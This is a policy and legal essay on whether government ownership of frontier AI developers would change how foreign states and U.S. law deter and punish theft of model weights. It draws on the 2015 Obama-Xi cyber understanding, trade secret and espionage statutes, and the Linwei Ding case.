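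Attacking the state project is still profitable, but the thief's expected profit has dropped from 30 to 3, even though the penalty has almost disappeared. If the government manages to keep penalties as firm as they were for the company, the thief can expect a loss and has no reason to attack. Legitimacy therefore decides whether this attack is worthwhile. That is no longer true if the chance of success falls to 10 percent, because the expected gain of 15 is then less than the operating cost alone.

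With these values for V and C, the difference between accepted spying and firm penalties changes the thief's decision only if the chance of success is between 18 and about 23 percent. Below that range the thief wouldn't attack in either case, and above it the thief would attack in both. If the chance of success stays at 20 percent, legitimacy matters only when the model is worth between 135 and 175 to the thief. A government that feared losing the AI race might well value the model at 200, and would then attack despite firm penalties, because its expected gain of 40 would exceed the threshold of 35.

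So legitimacy changes the decision only in close cases, at least while the penalty is small compared with the prize. If condemnation brought an expected penalty of 40 instead of 10, it would change the decision for any chance of success between 18 and 43 percent, which is no longer a narrow range. Charges against officers who will never stand trial seem to carry a penalty closer to 10 than to 40.

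Legitimacy also matters more when operating costs are low. Karl Mueller points out in a footnote that denial depends on attackers having something substantial to lose, because an attacker who risks almost nothing may as well try even when success is very unlikely. Suppose the operation against the best-defended state project cost 8 instead of 25. The attack would then be worthwhile if other states accepted it (15 against 10) but not if they punished it firmly (15 against 18). Gekker and colleagues say that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of software flaws and shortening attacks, so the cost of hacking may well be falling. Getting into a laboratory with no outside connections probably still requires recruiting an insider, which is slow and dangerous. A government that relied on ordinary network defenses would have more reason to worry about how other states viewed the theft.

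The inequality also assumes that the same decision-maker gets the gain and bears the penalty. In practice, an intelligence service gets the credit for a stolen model, while exporters and banks suffer under the sanctions. Penalties therefore probably deter theft less than the inequality implies.

### Guarding a company like a state project

No term in the inequality refers to the owner. Suppose the government gave a private developer the same protection as the state project in the table, so that an attack had a 20 percent chance of success and cost 25. Suppose also that the model was worth 150 and the expected penalty stayed at 10 because other states still saw the theft as commercial espionage. The attack would not be worthwhile, since the expected gain of 30 is less than the combined cost and penalty of 35. An attack on the equally well-guarded state project would be worthwhile, because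 other states accept spying on it and the expected penalty is therefore lower.

That ordering doesn't depend on the invented numbers. If two laboratories have the same technology and the same defenses, a thief will prefer the one where theft carries the lighter penalty, which, according to the legitimacy argument, is the government's. Anyone who supports nationalization for security reasons therefore has to show that the government can't or won't protect a company it doesn't own to the same standard.

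In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Arnold argues that a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary" and proposes sorting models into tiers by risk. For the highest tier, the government would audit the data centers, vet and clear the staff, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. It would share the cost with the laboratories through partnerships. Most AI development would remain unregulated.

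*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, in which the US national security community would run the physical, cyber and personnel security of the computing sites. It also notes that some security measures might count as discrimination if a company adopted them without a government mandate. Solving that problem would require a law, but not state ownership. Harris and Harris are interested in a national project, but they want excellent security at the existing laboratories even if that project never happens.

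The same approach has become prominent in Washington. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on November 30, argues that the government must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. Ten days earlier, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One group of its recommendations covers stronger defenses and threat-information sharing, and another is titled "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The committee therefore wants both denial and punishment to protect developers that are still privately owned.

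Ownership would still have some advantages. A private developer can resist expensive security rules, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company will sometimes refuse the government outright. A law that bound every laboratory equally would ease the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, but companies could lobby against it or comply halfheartedly. A government that owned the laboratories could order them to adopt the security measures. However, a purchase of that size would take time and require money from Congress, and a security law seems easier to pass.

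A promise to retaliate for a theft from a company may also be hard to believe, because it is unclear whether an American president would risk a confrontation with China over a file that belongs to Anthropic's shareholders. Leaders dislike committing themselves in advance, and Karl Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out threats of this kind over the past decade. A president who had taken over the laboratory would have a personal stake in the response without having promised anything. That stake is probably the most that ownership itself could add to punishment, and it would have to outweigh the habit, visible after the OPM breach, of treating thefts from the government as legitimate espionage.

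Private ownership might not preserve the old norm for long either. Arnold's plan would make the weights of the most dangerous models state secrets while companies still owned them. A private developer would then look even more like the defense contractors whose losses Clapper treated as espionage, and it would have to rely more on its security.

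## The case that the thief's purpose matters more than the target's owner

Both arguments so far depend on states judging a theft by its victim, tolerating theft from governments and condemning theft from companies. Yet Clapper treated the theft of fighter designs as espionage, even though they were stolen from private contractors. Perhaps he did so because China wanted the designs for its air force. If states judge a theft by its purpose, they should condemn one that helps companies compete and accept one that serves spies or soldiers, so nationalizing the developer wouldn't change their judgment.

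The main evidence for this view is the wording of the rule against commercial espionage. American officials developed the rule over about forty years, and China and the rest of the G20 accepted a version of it in 2015.

### Forty years of American practice

Rascoff's *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms* traces the American rule back to at least the 1970s. During the Nixon administration, a presidential board of intelligence advisers considered whether spies should help Detroit's carmakers against their Japanese competitors. The members thought the Detroit companies needed support but saw conflicts of interest in the government providing it. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Jimmy Carter, considered dropping the rule and asked what counted as national security if the economy didn't. He gave up the idea when his senior staff protested.

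The argument came back after the Cold War, when some members of Congress saw little use for the CIA. At hearings in 1992, Representative Dan Glickman said that the decline of American industry put the country at more risk than the former Russian empire did. Robert Gates, the CIA's director, told the same hearings that the agency would not engage in commercial espionage. The Clinton administration reviewed the question and agreed with him.

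Until 2014 this was only a policy, and outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies followed it. Obama put it in writing that January, after Edward Snowden had exposed the scale of NSA surveillance. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014) allows American agencies to collect foreign private commercial information or trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and forbids doing so to give American companies a commercial advantage. The NSA can therefore break into a foreign company's network if it has a security reason.

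Former officials have usually defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that if the CIA stole trade secrets for American business, it would have to decide which companies got them. Rascoff doubts that this explains much, since Boeing has no significant American competitor in its main business and the agencies still won't spy for it. He quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who offers a more cynical explanation. The United States gains little by stealing trade secrets for its firms and loses a lot when other countries do it, so it favors a ban. The ban still lets it spy on foreign trade negotiators, which it does very well. Rascoff puts more weight on the culture of the CIA, where one officer told Gates that he would give his life for his country, "but not for a company."

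These explanations are mostly about the firms that would receive the secrets, so they would apply just as well if American spies took the secrets from a foreign state enterprise. Officials like to use the example that the NSA may not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing. The French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of Airbus, and nobody seems to think this makes it acceptable to steal its designs for Boeing.

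The rule has a large exception. Rascoff concludes that American agencies are apparently allowed to enrich particular firms as long as they describe the purpose as national security. They can, for instance, give a defense contractor intelligence it needs to develop a weapon. By the same logic, the NSA could steal a Chinese model and pass it to Anthropic's engineers for work on American cyber operations. If Anthropic also learned something that helped it sell more subscriptions, officials could call this a side effect.

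### What Obama and Xi agreed

The 2015 understanding is a single sentence in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on Xi's state visit. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) reports that no Chinese leader had previously recognized the American distinction between hacking for commercial purposes and for national security. Two months later, the G20 (2015) adopted almost the same sentence at its summit in Antalya, Turkey. Obama told reporters there that the United States had drafted the G20's norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. Each part of the sentence limits what the understanding covers.

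The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" certain thefts. The promise covers a state's own hackers and any contractors it knowingly helps, but not a Chinese company that steals from an American one without the Chinese government's knowledge.

The promise covers "cyber-enabled" theft, so it may not apply when a foreign service recruits an engineer to carry a drive out of the building, though a lawyer could argue that copying a file is always cyber-enabled. This limit matters most for a federal laboratory. If the government keeps the weights on machines with no outside connection, a thief will probably need an insider, and the promise might then not cover the theft because of the method used. The same would be true of a private company that took the same precautions.

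The stolen material must be "intellectual property, including trade secrets or other confidential business information". Governments can hold patents, and state enterprises have trade secrets, so the victim need not be private. The weights of a nationalized OpenAI that still sold ChatGPT subscriptions would clearly qualify. A model that a federal laboratory trained only for the NSA is a harder case, because calling it business information would be odd. It might still count as intellectual property, since business information is only one example of it.

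Finally, the thief must act "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". These operative words concern what the thief wants to achieve and who is supposed to benefit. Obama and Xi did not specify that the victim had to be a company or that the companies that benefit had to be private.

The rules for American spies are less clear on ownership. The 2014 directive restricts the collection of "foreign private commercial information", and President Biden kept the word "private" when he restated the rule in the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022). He also listed entities "controlled by" a foreign government as legitimate subjects of signals intelligence. An NSA lawyer could argue that a state-owned Chinese developer therefore has no private commercial information to protect. The oversight board, PCLOB (2025), found that the intelligence agencies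 had updated their procedures to comply with the order, so the wording has some practical importance.

But even that lawyer couldn't approve a theft meant to help Google win customers. Biden's order allows signals intelligence only for listed security objectives, and commercial success isn't one of them, whoever owns the target. The list does include improving America's own "collection or operational capabilities" in support of another listed objective. Stealing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would fit that description well.

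### Four thefts of model weights

The difference between judging by victim and judging by purpose is clearest when the two vary separately. Suppose a foreign service steals a model's weights over a network, from either a company or a state laboratory, for a specific recipient.

| Victim | Intended recipient | Does the 2015 wording forbid the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Rival company | Yes |
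| Company | Army | No |
| State laboratory | Company | Yes, if the weights count as intellectual property |
| State laboratory | State laboratory | No, unless the recipient supplies companies |

Changing who receives the stolen material turns legitimate espionage into clearly illegitimate espionage in every case, while changing the victim from a company to a state laboratory never does.

Obama and Xi meant their promise to rule out robbing a company to help its rival. If the Chinese army stole Anthropic's weights to look for weaknesses in American military networks, it would not break that promise, even though Anthropic is a private company. American prosecutors could still charge the hackers. The army might also give the model to an arms manufacturer, and Clapper was inconsistent about whether that would count as stealing to help a company.

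The 2015 wording conflicts most directly with the ownership argument when a state laboratory is robbed to benefit a company. Suppose Chinese hackers took a model from a federal laboratory and gave it to DeepSeek so that DeepSeek could compete with ChatGPT. An official who judged by the victim would call this ordinary spying on a government, but under the 2015 wording it is as bad as stealing a model from OpenAI.

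Theft from one state laboratory for another is the ordinary kind of spying that officials accepted in the case of the personnel records. It is also the only one of the four kinds of theft that is acceptable under both ways of judging.

Thieves would rarely have only one recipient in mind, especially for something as easy to copy as model weights. An intelligence service could give one copy to its hackers and another to a commercial developer. Obama and Xi did not specify whether helping companies had to be the thief's only purpose, its main purpose or one of several. If any commercial intent is enough, their promise covers almost every theft of a leading model, because almost every government wants its AI companies to do well. If commercial intent has to be the main purpose, the victim will hardly ever be able to prove a violation.

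### When the thief's own developers belong to the state

State ownership of the recipient matters more than state ownership of the target. But Chinese state enterprises such as steelmakers are still companies, and they were among the alleged beneficiaries in the American charges of 2014. Stealing weights for a state-owned developer that sells its models would therefore break the promise as clearly as stealing them for a private one.

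If China moved all its frontier work into a military institute with no customers, weights that Chinese spies stole for the institute would not give any company a competitive advantage. If the institute later published a model built from those weights for any Chinese firm to use, this could count as helping "commercial sectors", but only if the spies had intended it at the time of the theft.

The same reasoning applies to the United States. As far as the wording goes, nationalizing American AI developers would not give China permission to steal their weights for Chinese companies, but it would give American spies more freedom. At present, the NSA would have trouble justifying the theft of a DeepSeek model to help OpenAI keep its lead. If OpenAI were a federal agency that did only government work, the theft would be easier to justify because it would serve the US government instead of a company.

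American officials might not welcome this. They have had the most to gain from a rule that protects companies, and China could copy the arrangement at once.

### A private victim and an accepted theft

American intelligence officers have sometimes openly accepted the theft of private secrets. In October 2016, the Obama administration had just accused Russia of directing the theft of emails from American political organizations, including the Democratic Party. Michael Hayden, who had earlier called the theft of the personnel files honorable, described the theft of the party's emails as "honorable state espionage" and said that American services go after such material all the time, The Washington Times (2016) reported. Such material might show, for example, which of a party's promises a likely president believes in.

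A political party is not part of the government, even when it holds the presidency, so the emails were as privately owned as a company's sales records. Hayden accepted their theft because of what a foreign government could learn from them.

He objected to what the Russians did next. In his view, they went beyond espionage when they used the emails to interfere in the election, because they were then trying to influence Americans rather than learn about them. The victim was the same, and only the use of the emails changed. By the same logic, a foreign service that stole an AI model and kept it to itself would be spying, but it would go beyond espionage if it gave the model to a company to sell.

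Hayden had left government years earlier and spoke only for himself, but his view fits official policy. Biden's 2022 order includes foreign political organizations among the legitimate subjects of signals intelligence. The comparison with AI is weaker on harm. Stolen emails can embarrass a party, but a foreign service that uses a stolen model to break into American networks may do great damage while still doing normal intelligence work. Judging by purpose would excuse that theft and condemn a far less harmful one that helped a Chinese firm sell cheaper chatbots.

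### What international law prohibits

The 2015 understanding and the G20 statement are political commitments, not treaties, and international law barely restricts peacetime espionage. In *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, Fidler (2013) found very little law that a victim of economic espionage could use. A victim could argue that the theft violated its sovereignty, but Fidler didn't consider this a serious claim because so many states spy and tolerate spying. He also noted that no government treats cyber espionage as a prohibited use of force.

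Under trade law, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must protect trade secrets, but Fidler explains that this duty generally applies only within a member's own territory. China has to protect the secrets of an American company that operates in Shanghai, but the rules don't clearly stop a hacker in Shanghai from copying a file in California. A government that brought a claim would also have to prove that another government was responsible, which might mean revealing its own intelligence methods. WTO members had shown no interest in bringing such claims.

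The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Experts wrote it with the backing of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, and it does not bind any state. According to the center's online guide, *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the manual's position is that such espionage does not "per se violate international law", although the method might. A thief who damaged a laboratory's computers while breaking in could therefore be in more legal trouble than one who only copied files. Most of the experts thought that an otherwise illegal operation stays illegal when its purpose is espionage, while a minority thought that espionage excuses some such operations, according to the guide.

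CCDCOE notes that the experts also saw no legal difference between economic cyber espionage and any other kind. If international law doesn't prohibit stealing weights, neither nationalization nor a commercial purpose changes whether the theft is legal under it, so it can't settle which matters more. Only the victim's domestic law prohibits the theft, and that law would also cover a federal laboratory.

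Greg Austin made this point in *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage*, published in The Diplomat the week after the summit. He argued that no general international norm forbids states from collecting economic secrets, and that the Obama-Xi deal covers only collection intended to help companies compete. He was replying in part to a Council on Foreign Relations post, *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, which had welcomed the deal as a chance to spread the American norm worldwide. But the post also acknowledged that the deal wasn't binding law and that no international rule had recognized the norm before, so the two disagree less about the law than Austin's title suggests.

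Austin claims that the United States doesn't observe the distinction very strictly either. American intelligence agencies officially collect foreign scientific and technical secrets, including company designs, partly to counter other countries' advances. Since private firms do most American research, Austin thinks the government inevitably passes some of this intelligence to them. He cites an official document that describes about 10,000 companies with security clearances as potential partners. That shows the government has a way to share secrets with firms, but not that it gives them stolen designs to help them win sales.

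Austin is right that there was no general legal rule, and the G20 statement that followed didn't create one. But his objection doesn't help the ownership argument, because a state can also steal from private companies without breaking international law. His objection mainly shows how weak the commitment against commercial theft is. A state that steals weights for its companies breaks a promise to other governments, and the consequences depend on how those governments respond.

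### China, Inc.

Judging a theft by its purpose requires telling commercial purposes from security ones. Many governments never accepted this distinction, and Fidler included China among them in 2013. Williams argues in *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms* that the Chinese system makes the distinction very hard to draw, even for a government that says it accepts it.

One difficulty is telling whether an intelligence service that passes secrets to a large private Chinese company is helping a business or equipping part of the state, because the Chinese state and Chinese companies overlap. Williams cites research finding that at 95 of China's hundred largest private firms, the founder or effective controller had belonged to a central or local party or state body. The Communist Party has committees inside private firms and can move people between state and business jobs. Large private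 companies receive subsidies and carry out government policy much as state enterprises do.

Beijing also defines national security very broadly, as the plus sign in Williams's title indicates. Less than three months before Xi's visit to Washington, China adopted a National Security Law that covers the people's welfare and "sustainable economic and social development". A Chinese official who believed in this definition could steal trade secrets for a Chinese company and honestly describe the purpose as national security. Williams isn't sure that such theft would violate the intent clause as Beijing understands it.

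Frontier AI is close to a worst case for this problem. The same model can search for software flaws for spies and write code for a bank. Burke raises a similar concern about technologies with both civilian and military uses, and points out that neither Obama nor Xi explained where commercial hacking ended and security hacking began. If a Chinese intelligence service gave stolen weights to DeepSeek, Beijing could say that China's security depends on a strong AI industry. American officials say much the same about their own AI companies.

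The distinction has been weakening on the American side too. Williams quotes a 2017 tweet in which Trump said that "economic security IS national security". Rascoff had warned a year earlier that exceptions to the rule might undermine it as the government and companies worked more closely on cybersecurity. A federally owned AI developer with paying customers would bring the United States closer to the arrangement Williams describes in China. American spies who helped it would serve the government and a business at once, and American diplomats would find it harder to complain when Chinese spies did the same.

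Even so, this is not an argument for judging thefts by ownership. Williams wrote in *Cyberspace Norms and U.S.-China Relations* (2018) that the difficulty is not "a straightforward matter of government ownership", because private Chinese firms can serve the state as fully as state enterprises do. On the question of which hackers a state must answer for, the *Tallinn Manual* likewise holds that state ownership alone does not make a corporation an organ of the state. That rule concerns attackers, but it would be odd to treat ownership as decisive for victims when it is not decisive for attackers.

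### Guessing the purpose from the target

If a thief's purpose is hard to establish, governments may end up relying on ownership instead. Only the thief knows why it took the weights, and it has every reason to lie, but anyone can see whom it robbed. The victim's allies have to decide within weeks whether to join a protest, so they will tend to infer the purpose from the victim, suspecting commercial motives if it is a company and intelligence motives if it is a federal laboratory. Nationalization could then change the reaction to a theft even if every government sincerely believed that only purpose mattered.

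American prosecutors have made this kind of inference. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. Williams recounts that the indictment describes the markets each victim served and adds that the Trimble technology "had no military applications". The prosecutors were using the target to rule out what the United States would have considered normal spying. Fidler goes further and defines the two kinds of espionage by target. In his terms, traditional espionage takes protected information from a foreign government, and economic espionage takes trade secrets from private enterprises. By that definition, nationalizing an AI company would immediately turn the theft of its secrets from economic into traditional espionage.

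The Boyusec case also shows the weakness of inferring a technology's purpose from its owner. What the technology could do mattered, regardless of Trimble's ownership. Anthropic is a private company too, but prosecutors could not write the same sentence about its Mythos model, which the NSA has reportedly used against Chinese networks. They could perhaps write it about a nationalized model that only answered questions about tax forms. Ownership is a clue to purpose only because government laboratories tend to do more secret work than companies, and it is becoming a less reliable clue as companies take on secret work.

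CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes privately owned AI being used in a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, are also bringing AI into their work. The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the AI work takes place in less restricted areas around them. A hacker who entered those areas to steal a company's AI secrets could also come across information related to nuclear weapons.

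CSIS warns that American officials might mistake such an intrusion for reconnaissance of nuclear systems, even if the thief wanted only commercial secrets. They might then retaliate when they would otherwise have done little or nothing. CSIS expects this danger to make some adversaries more cautious. OpenAI would still own the stolen property, so officials would interpret the theft differently because of its location.

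This supports the idea that governments guess at purpose from what they can see, but it counts against the expectation that the guess will make theft more acceptable. The ownership argument depends on a theft from a federal laboratory looking like routine spying, but if the laboratory is nuclear, the theft might look like preparation for war. Officials could agree that the purpose was military and react much more strongly than they would to a theft from a business.

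The guess also matters less as more evidence comes in. Suppose officials in an allied country initially see a 60 percent chance that a theft was commercial if the victim was a company, but only a 30 percent chance if it was a federal laboratory. They then wait six months to see whether a company in the thief's country releases a model very similar to the stolen one. Suppose this would happen after 80 percent of commercial thefts, and also after 10 percent of intelligence thefts because a developer might have built a similar model independently or by distillation. Such a release is therefore eight times as likely if the theft was commercial.

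For the company, the initial odds of a commercial purpose are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A suspicious release multiplies them by eight, to 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92 percent. For the federal laboratory, the same calculation raises the probability from 30 percent to 77 percent. Without such a release, the estimates fall to 25 percent for the company and 9 percent for the laboratory. Either way, the gap due to ownership shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 15. These numbers are invented, but any good evidence of how the thief used the model would have a similar effect.

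A government can't always wait six months, and a careful intelligence service would leave little evidence of how it used the weights. Ownership would therefore matter most in the early weeks, when the victim is looking for allies and deciding what to say in public. A government that wanted allies to see a theft from its nationalized developer as commercial could make this more likely by keeping the developer's customers and accounts, publishing its commercial work and keeping its main models out of the weapons laboratories. But the government would then have to give up much of the secrecy and military protection that made nationalization attractive.

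## Which penalties a government would lose and gain as owner

A government that nationalized an AI developer but kept it operating as a business would keep most of the developer's legal protection. The United States punishes theft from companies mainly through laws on trade secrets and trade, and theft from the government mainly through laws on national defense information. Most of these laws depend on facts like whether the stolen product is sold commercially and whether officials have classified it, rather than on whether the owner is public or private. Those facts tend to change when a company becomes an agency.

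The table lists the main tools. Prison terms and fines are the maximum for one person and one offense.

| Tool | Protected owner | What someone must show | Maximum penalty | Does it reach a foreign state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Any owner of a trade secret | The thief intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body it controls, would benefit | 15 years and $5 million | No, only people and companies |
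| Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Any owner of a trade secret tied to a product or service in commerce | The thief meant to benefit someone else economically and knew the owner would suffer | 10 years and $250,000 | No, only people and companies |
| Civil trade secret suit (section 1836) | As for section 1832 | Wrongful taking or use | Court orders and up to triple damages | Rarely, because states have immunity |
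| Import ban (Section 337) | An American industry | Unfair imports that injure the industry | Exclusion of the goods | No, only the importers |
| Tariffs (Section 301) | American commerce | A foreign government's unreasonable conduct burdens it | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Americans and American entities | A significant theft that threatens security or the economy | Frozen assets and visa bans | Mainly people and companies |
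| Cyber sanctions order (EO 13694, as amended) | No particular owner for commercial theft; Americans, allies and the US government for break-ins | Commercial gain, or a serious threat to security | Frozen assets and visa bans | Yes, including spy agencies |
| Espionage Act (sections 793, 794 and 798) | No particular owner | Misuse of defense or classified communications secrets | Life, or death in a few cases | No, only people |
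| Theft of government property (section 641) | The government, including for goods made under contract | Knowing theft | 10 years | No, only people and companies |
| Expulsion of diplomats | No particular owner | Nothing | Removal from the country | Yes |
| Covert response | No particular owner | A presidential decision | No fixed limit | Yes |

### Penalties for stealing business secrets

Congress created both trade secret crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For the more serious one, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. A company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls can be a foreign instrumentality. Stealing weights for a state-owned Chinese developer would therefore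 count, but stealing them for a purely private one would count only if the thief also intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

Prosecutors can charge ordinary trade secret theft without showing a link to a foreign government, but they must show that the secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. ChatGPT easily meets that condition, but a model that a federal laboratory trained only for the NSA might not.

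The same condition applies to civil suits, in which the owner of a secret asks a federal court for damages or an order barring its use. OpenAI could sue a Chinese developer that used its weights, but would have trouble collecting damages if the developer had no American assets. It probably couldn't sue the Chinese government at all. Fidler records a 2013 proposal to let American owners sue foreign governments that steal trade secrets, which would have required an exception to state immunity.

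Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act, the U.S. International Trade Commission can ban imports of products made with stolen secrets if they seriously injure an American industry. But a stolen model can reach customers over the internet, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission cannot block electronic transmissions because they are not "articles" under the law. The commission could still ban imports of robots that contained the model. A government agency that sold nothing, however, would have trouble showing that it was part of an injured industry.

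Tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act put pressure on the foreign state itself. The trade representative has to find that a foreign government's conduct burdens American commerce, and hacking of American companies was among the grounds for the 2018 tariffs on China. Theft from a government agency would meet that requirement less easily, unless the stolen model helped foreign companies take business from American ones. Fidler notes that such unilateral tariffs also break WTO rules unless the United States can rely on the national security exception. Officials might find that exception easier to claim for a stolen defense asset than for a company's lost subscriptions.

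Two kinds of sanctions directly cover stolen secrets, and they treat government owners differently. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreigners who take part in, or knowingly benefit from, significant thefts of trade secrets from "United States persons". That term covers citizens, permanent residents and entities organized under American law. OpenAI clearly qualifies, but it would be hard to argue that the Department of Energy does.

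Obama's cyber sanctions order of April 2015 covers hackers who take trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain, whoever owned the secrets. In January 2025 Biden extended it to break-ins that seriously threaten national security, including break-ins to the government's own networks. That month the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese hacker after a breach of its own systems (Dark Reading, *US Sanctions Chinese Hacker*). So the government no longer has to show a commercial motive to sanction someone who hacks an agency.

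Some other penalties depend on what a foreign company does and hardly at all on who its victim is. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting against American security or foreign policy interests. The paper proposes that, if Chinese developers kept copying American models, the president would declare an emergency, limit their access to American cloud computing and eventually freeze their assets. The government could use the same measures against a developer that received weights stolen from a federal laboratory.

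### Whether government weights can be a trade secret

No court appears to have decided whether a federal agency's model weights can be a trade secret. Under the 1996 act, a trade secret is business, scientific or technical information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others don't know it. The owner is any "person or entity" with title to the secret or a license to use it. Potential value is enough, so the owner doesn't have to sell anything. Weights in a federal laboratory would seem to qualify, since a rival developer would pay a great deal for them.

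However, Congress seems not to have considered the government's own research results trade secrets. A federal law on joint projects with companies lets a government laboratory withhold results for up to five years if they would have been a trade secret had a non-federal partner supplied them. Congress probably wouldn't have worded the test that way if it thought the government's results were already trade secrets. But that law concerns the release of information to the public, and a court could well read the criminal law more broadly.

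Prosecutors could arguably bring an economic espionage charge over weights taken from an agency, because section 1831 does not require a link to commerce. Ordinary trade secret theft would be harder to prove unless the agency offered the model to customers. A contractor-run laboratory is an intermediate case. The Energy Department's contracts generally give the government ownership of the data and software its laboratories produce, but a contractor with a license to the weights might also count as an owner.

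International trade law adds little protection. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let "natural and legal persons" protect commercially valuable secrets from dishonest commercial practices. A state-owned company with customers would qualify about as well as a private one, but an agency that did only secret work would have a weaker claim. The agreement's territorial limit means that neither the state-owned company nor the agency would get much help against hackers abroad.

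### Penalties for stealing state secrets

The Espionage Act protects information about the national defense, and a private company can hold such information. Someone who gathers it, passes it on or keeps it without permission can get up to 10 years in prison under section 793. Delivering it to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment under section 794. The death penalty is possible if the information directly concerned nuclear weapons, codes or a major weapons system, or if it led to the death of an American agent. Section 798 sets a penalty of up to 10 years for disclosing classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and it might cover a model the NSA had adapted to break foreign codes.

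The Espionage Act doesn't automatically cover a private developer's weights, because courts have generally limited it to information that the government itself has tried to keep secret. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. They couldn't simply classify weights that Anthropic had trained with its own money, but they could as soon as the government bought them. Arnold's plan to make the most dangerous private models state secrets would therefore need a contract with the developer or a new law.

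The law against stealing government property may not cover copying a file. It covers things of value that belong to the United States and property that a company is making for the government under contract, but federal courts have disagreed about whether it covers information itself or only the paper or drive that holds it. A defense lawyer would point out that a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

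Expulsion and covert action don't depend on ownership. Fidler explains that unless China waives a Chinese diplomat's immunity, the United States can't prosecute the diplomat for economic espionage and can only send the diplomat home. The same limit applies whether the diplomat recruited an engineer at Los Alamos or at Anthropic. The president can order covert action for foreign policy reasons important to national security, and a 2018 law lets the military respond to sustained Chinese cyberattacks on either the government or the American people. Ownership might make a president more willing to use these powers, but it wouldn't expand them.

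### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove that a theft was meant to help a foreign government. Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he wanted to help China make its computing power internationally competitive.

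Prosecutors divided the stolen material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each. Ding asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the economic espionage law does not require such sponsorship. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

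Chhabria still acquitted Ding of the more serious charges, economic espionage, on August 20, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government, and that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Most of the copying had happened months earlier. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reported that Chhabria had questioned the use of Ding's later conduct to show what he intended when he took the files, before issuing the ruling.

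The seven remaining convictions each carried up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than one year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his convictions.

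The Second Circuit accepted similar evidence in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), when it upheld a turbine engineer's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Xiaoqing Zheng had started two businesses in China, asked local governments there for money and explained how the businesses fitted national policy, according to the summary in the Federal Reporter. He also sent his employer's secrets to a partner in China. Zheng's dealings with local governments were more extensive than Ding's, but the two decisions are still hard to reconcile completely. The government's appeal in Ding's case goes to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, so the ruling would also matter for thefts from OpenAI and Anthropic.

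If Ding had taken classified files from a federal laboratory, prosecutors could have avoided the dispute by charging him with keeping national defense information without permission, which doesn't require proof that he had a foreign government in mind. He wouldn't necessarily have spent longer in prison, since Chhabria could already have sentenced him to decades and chose not to.

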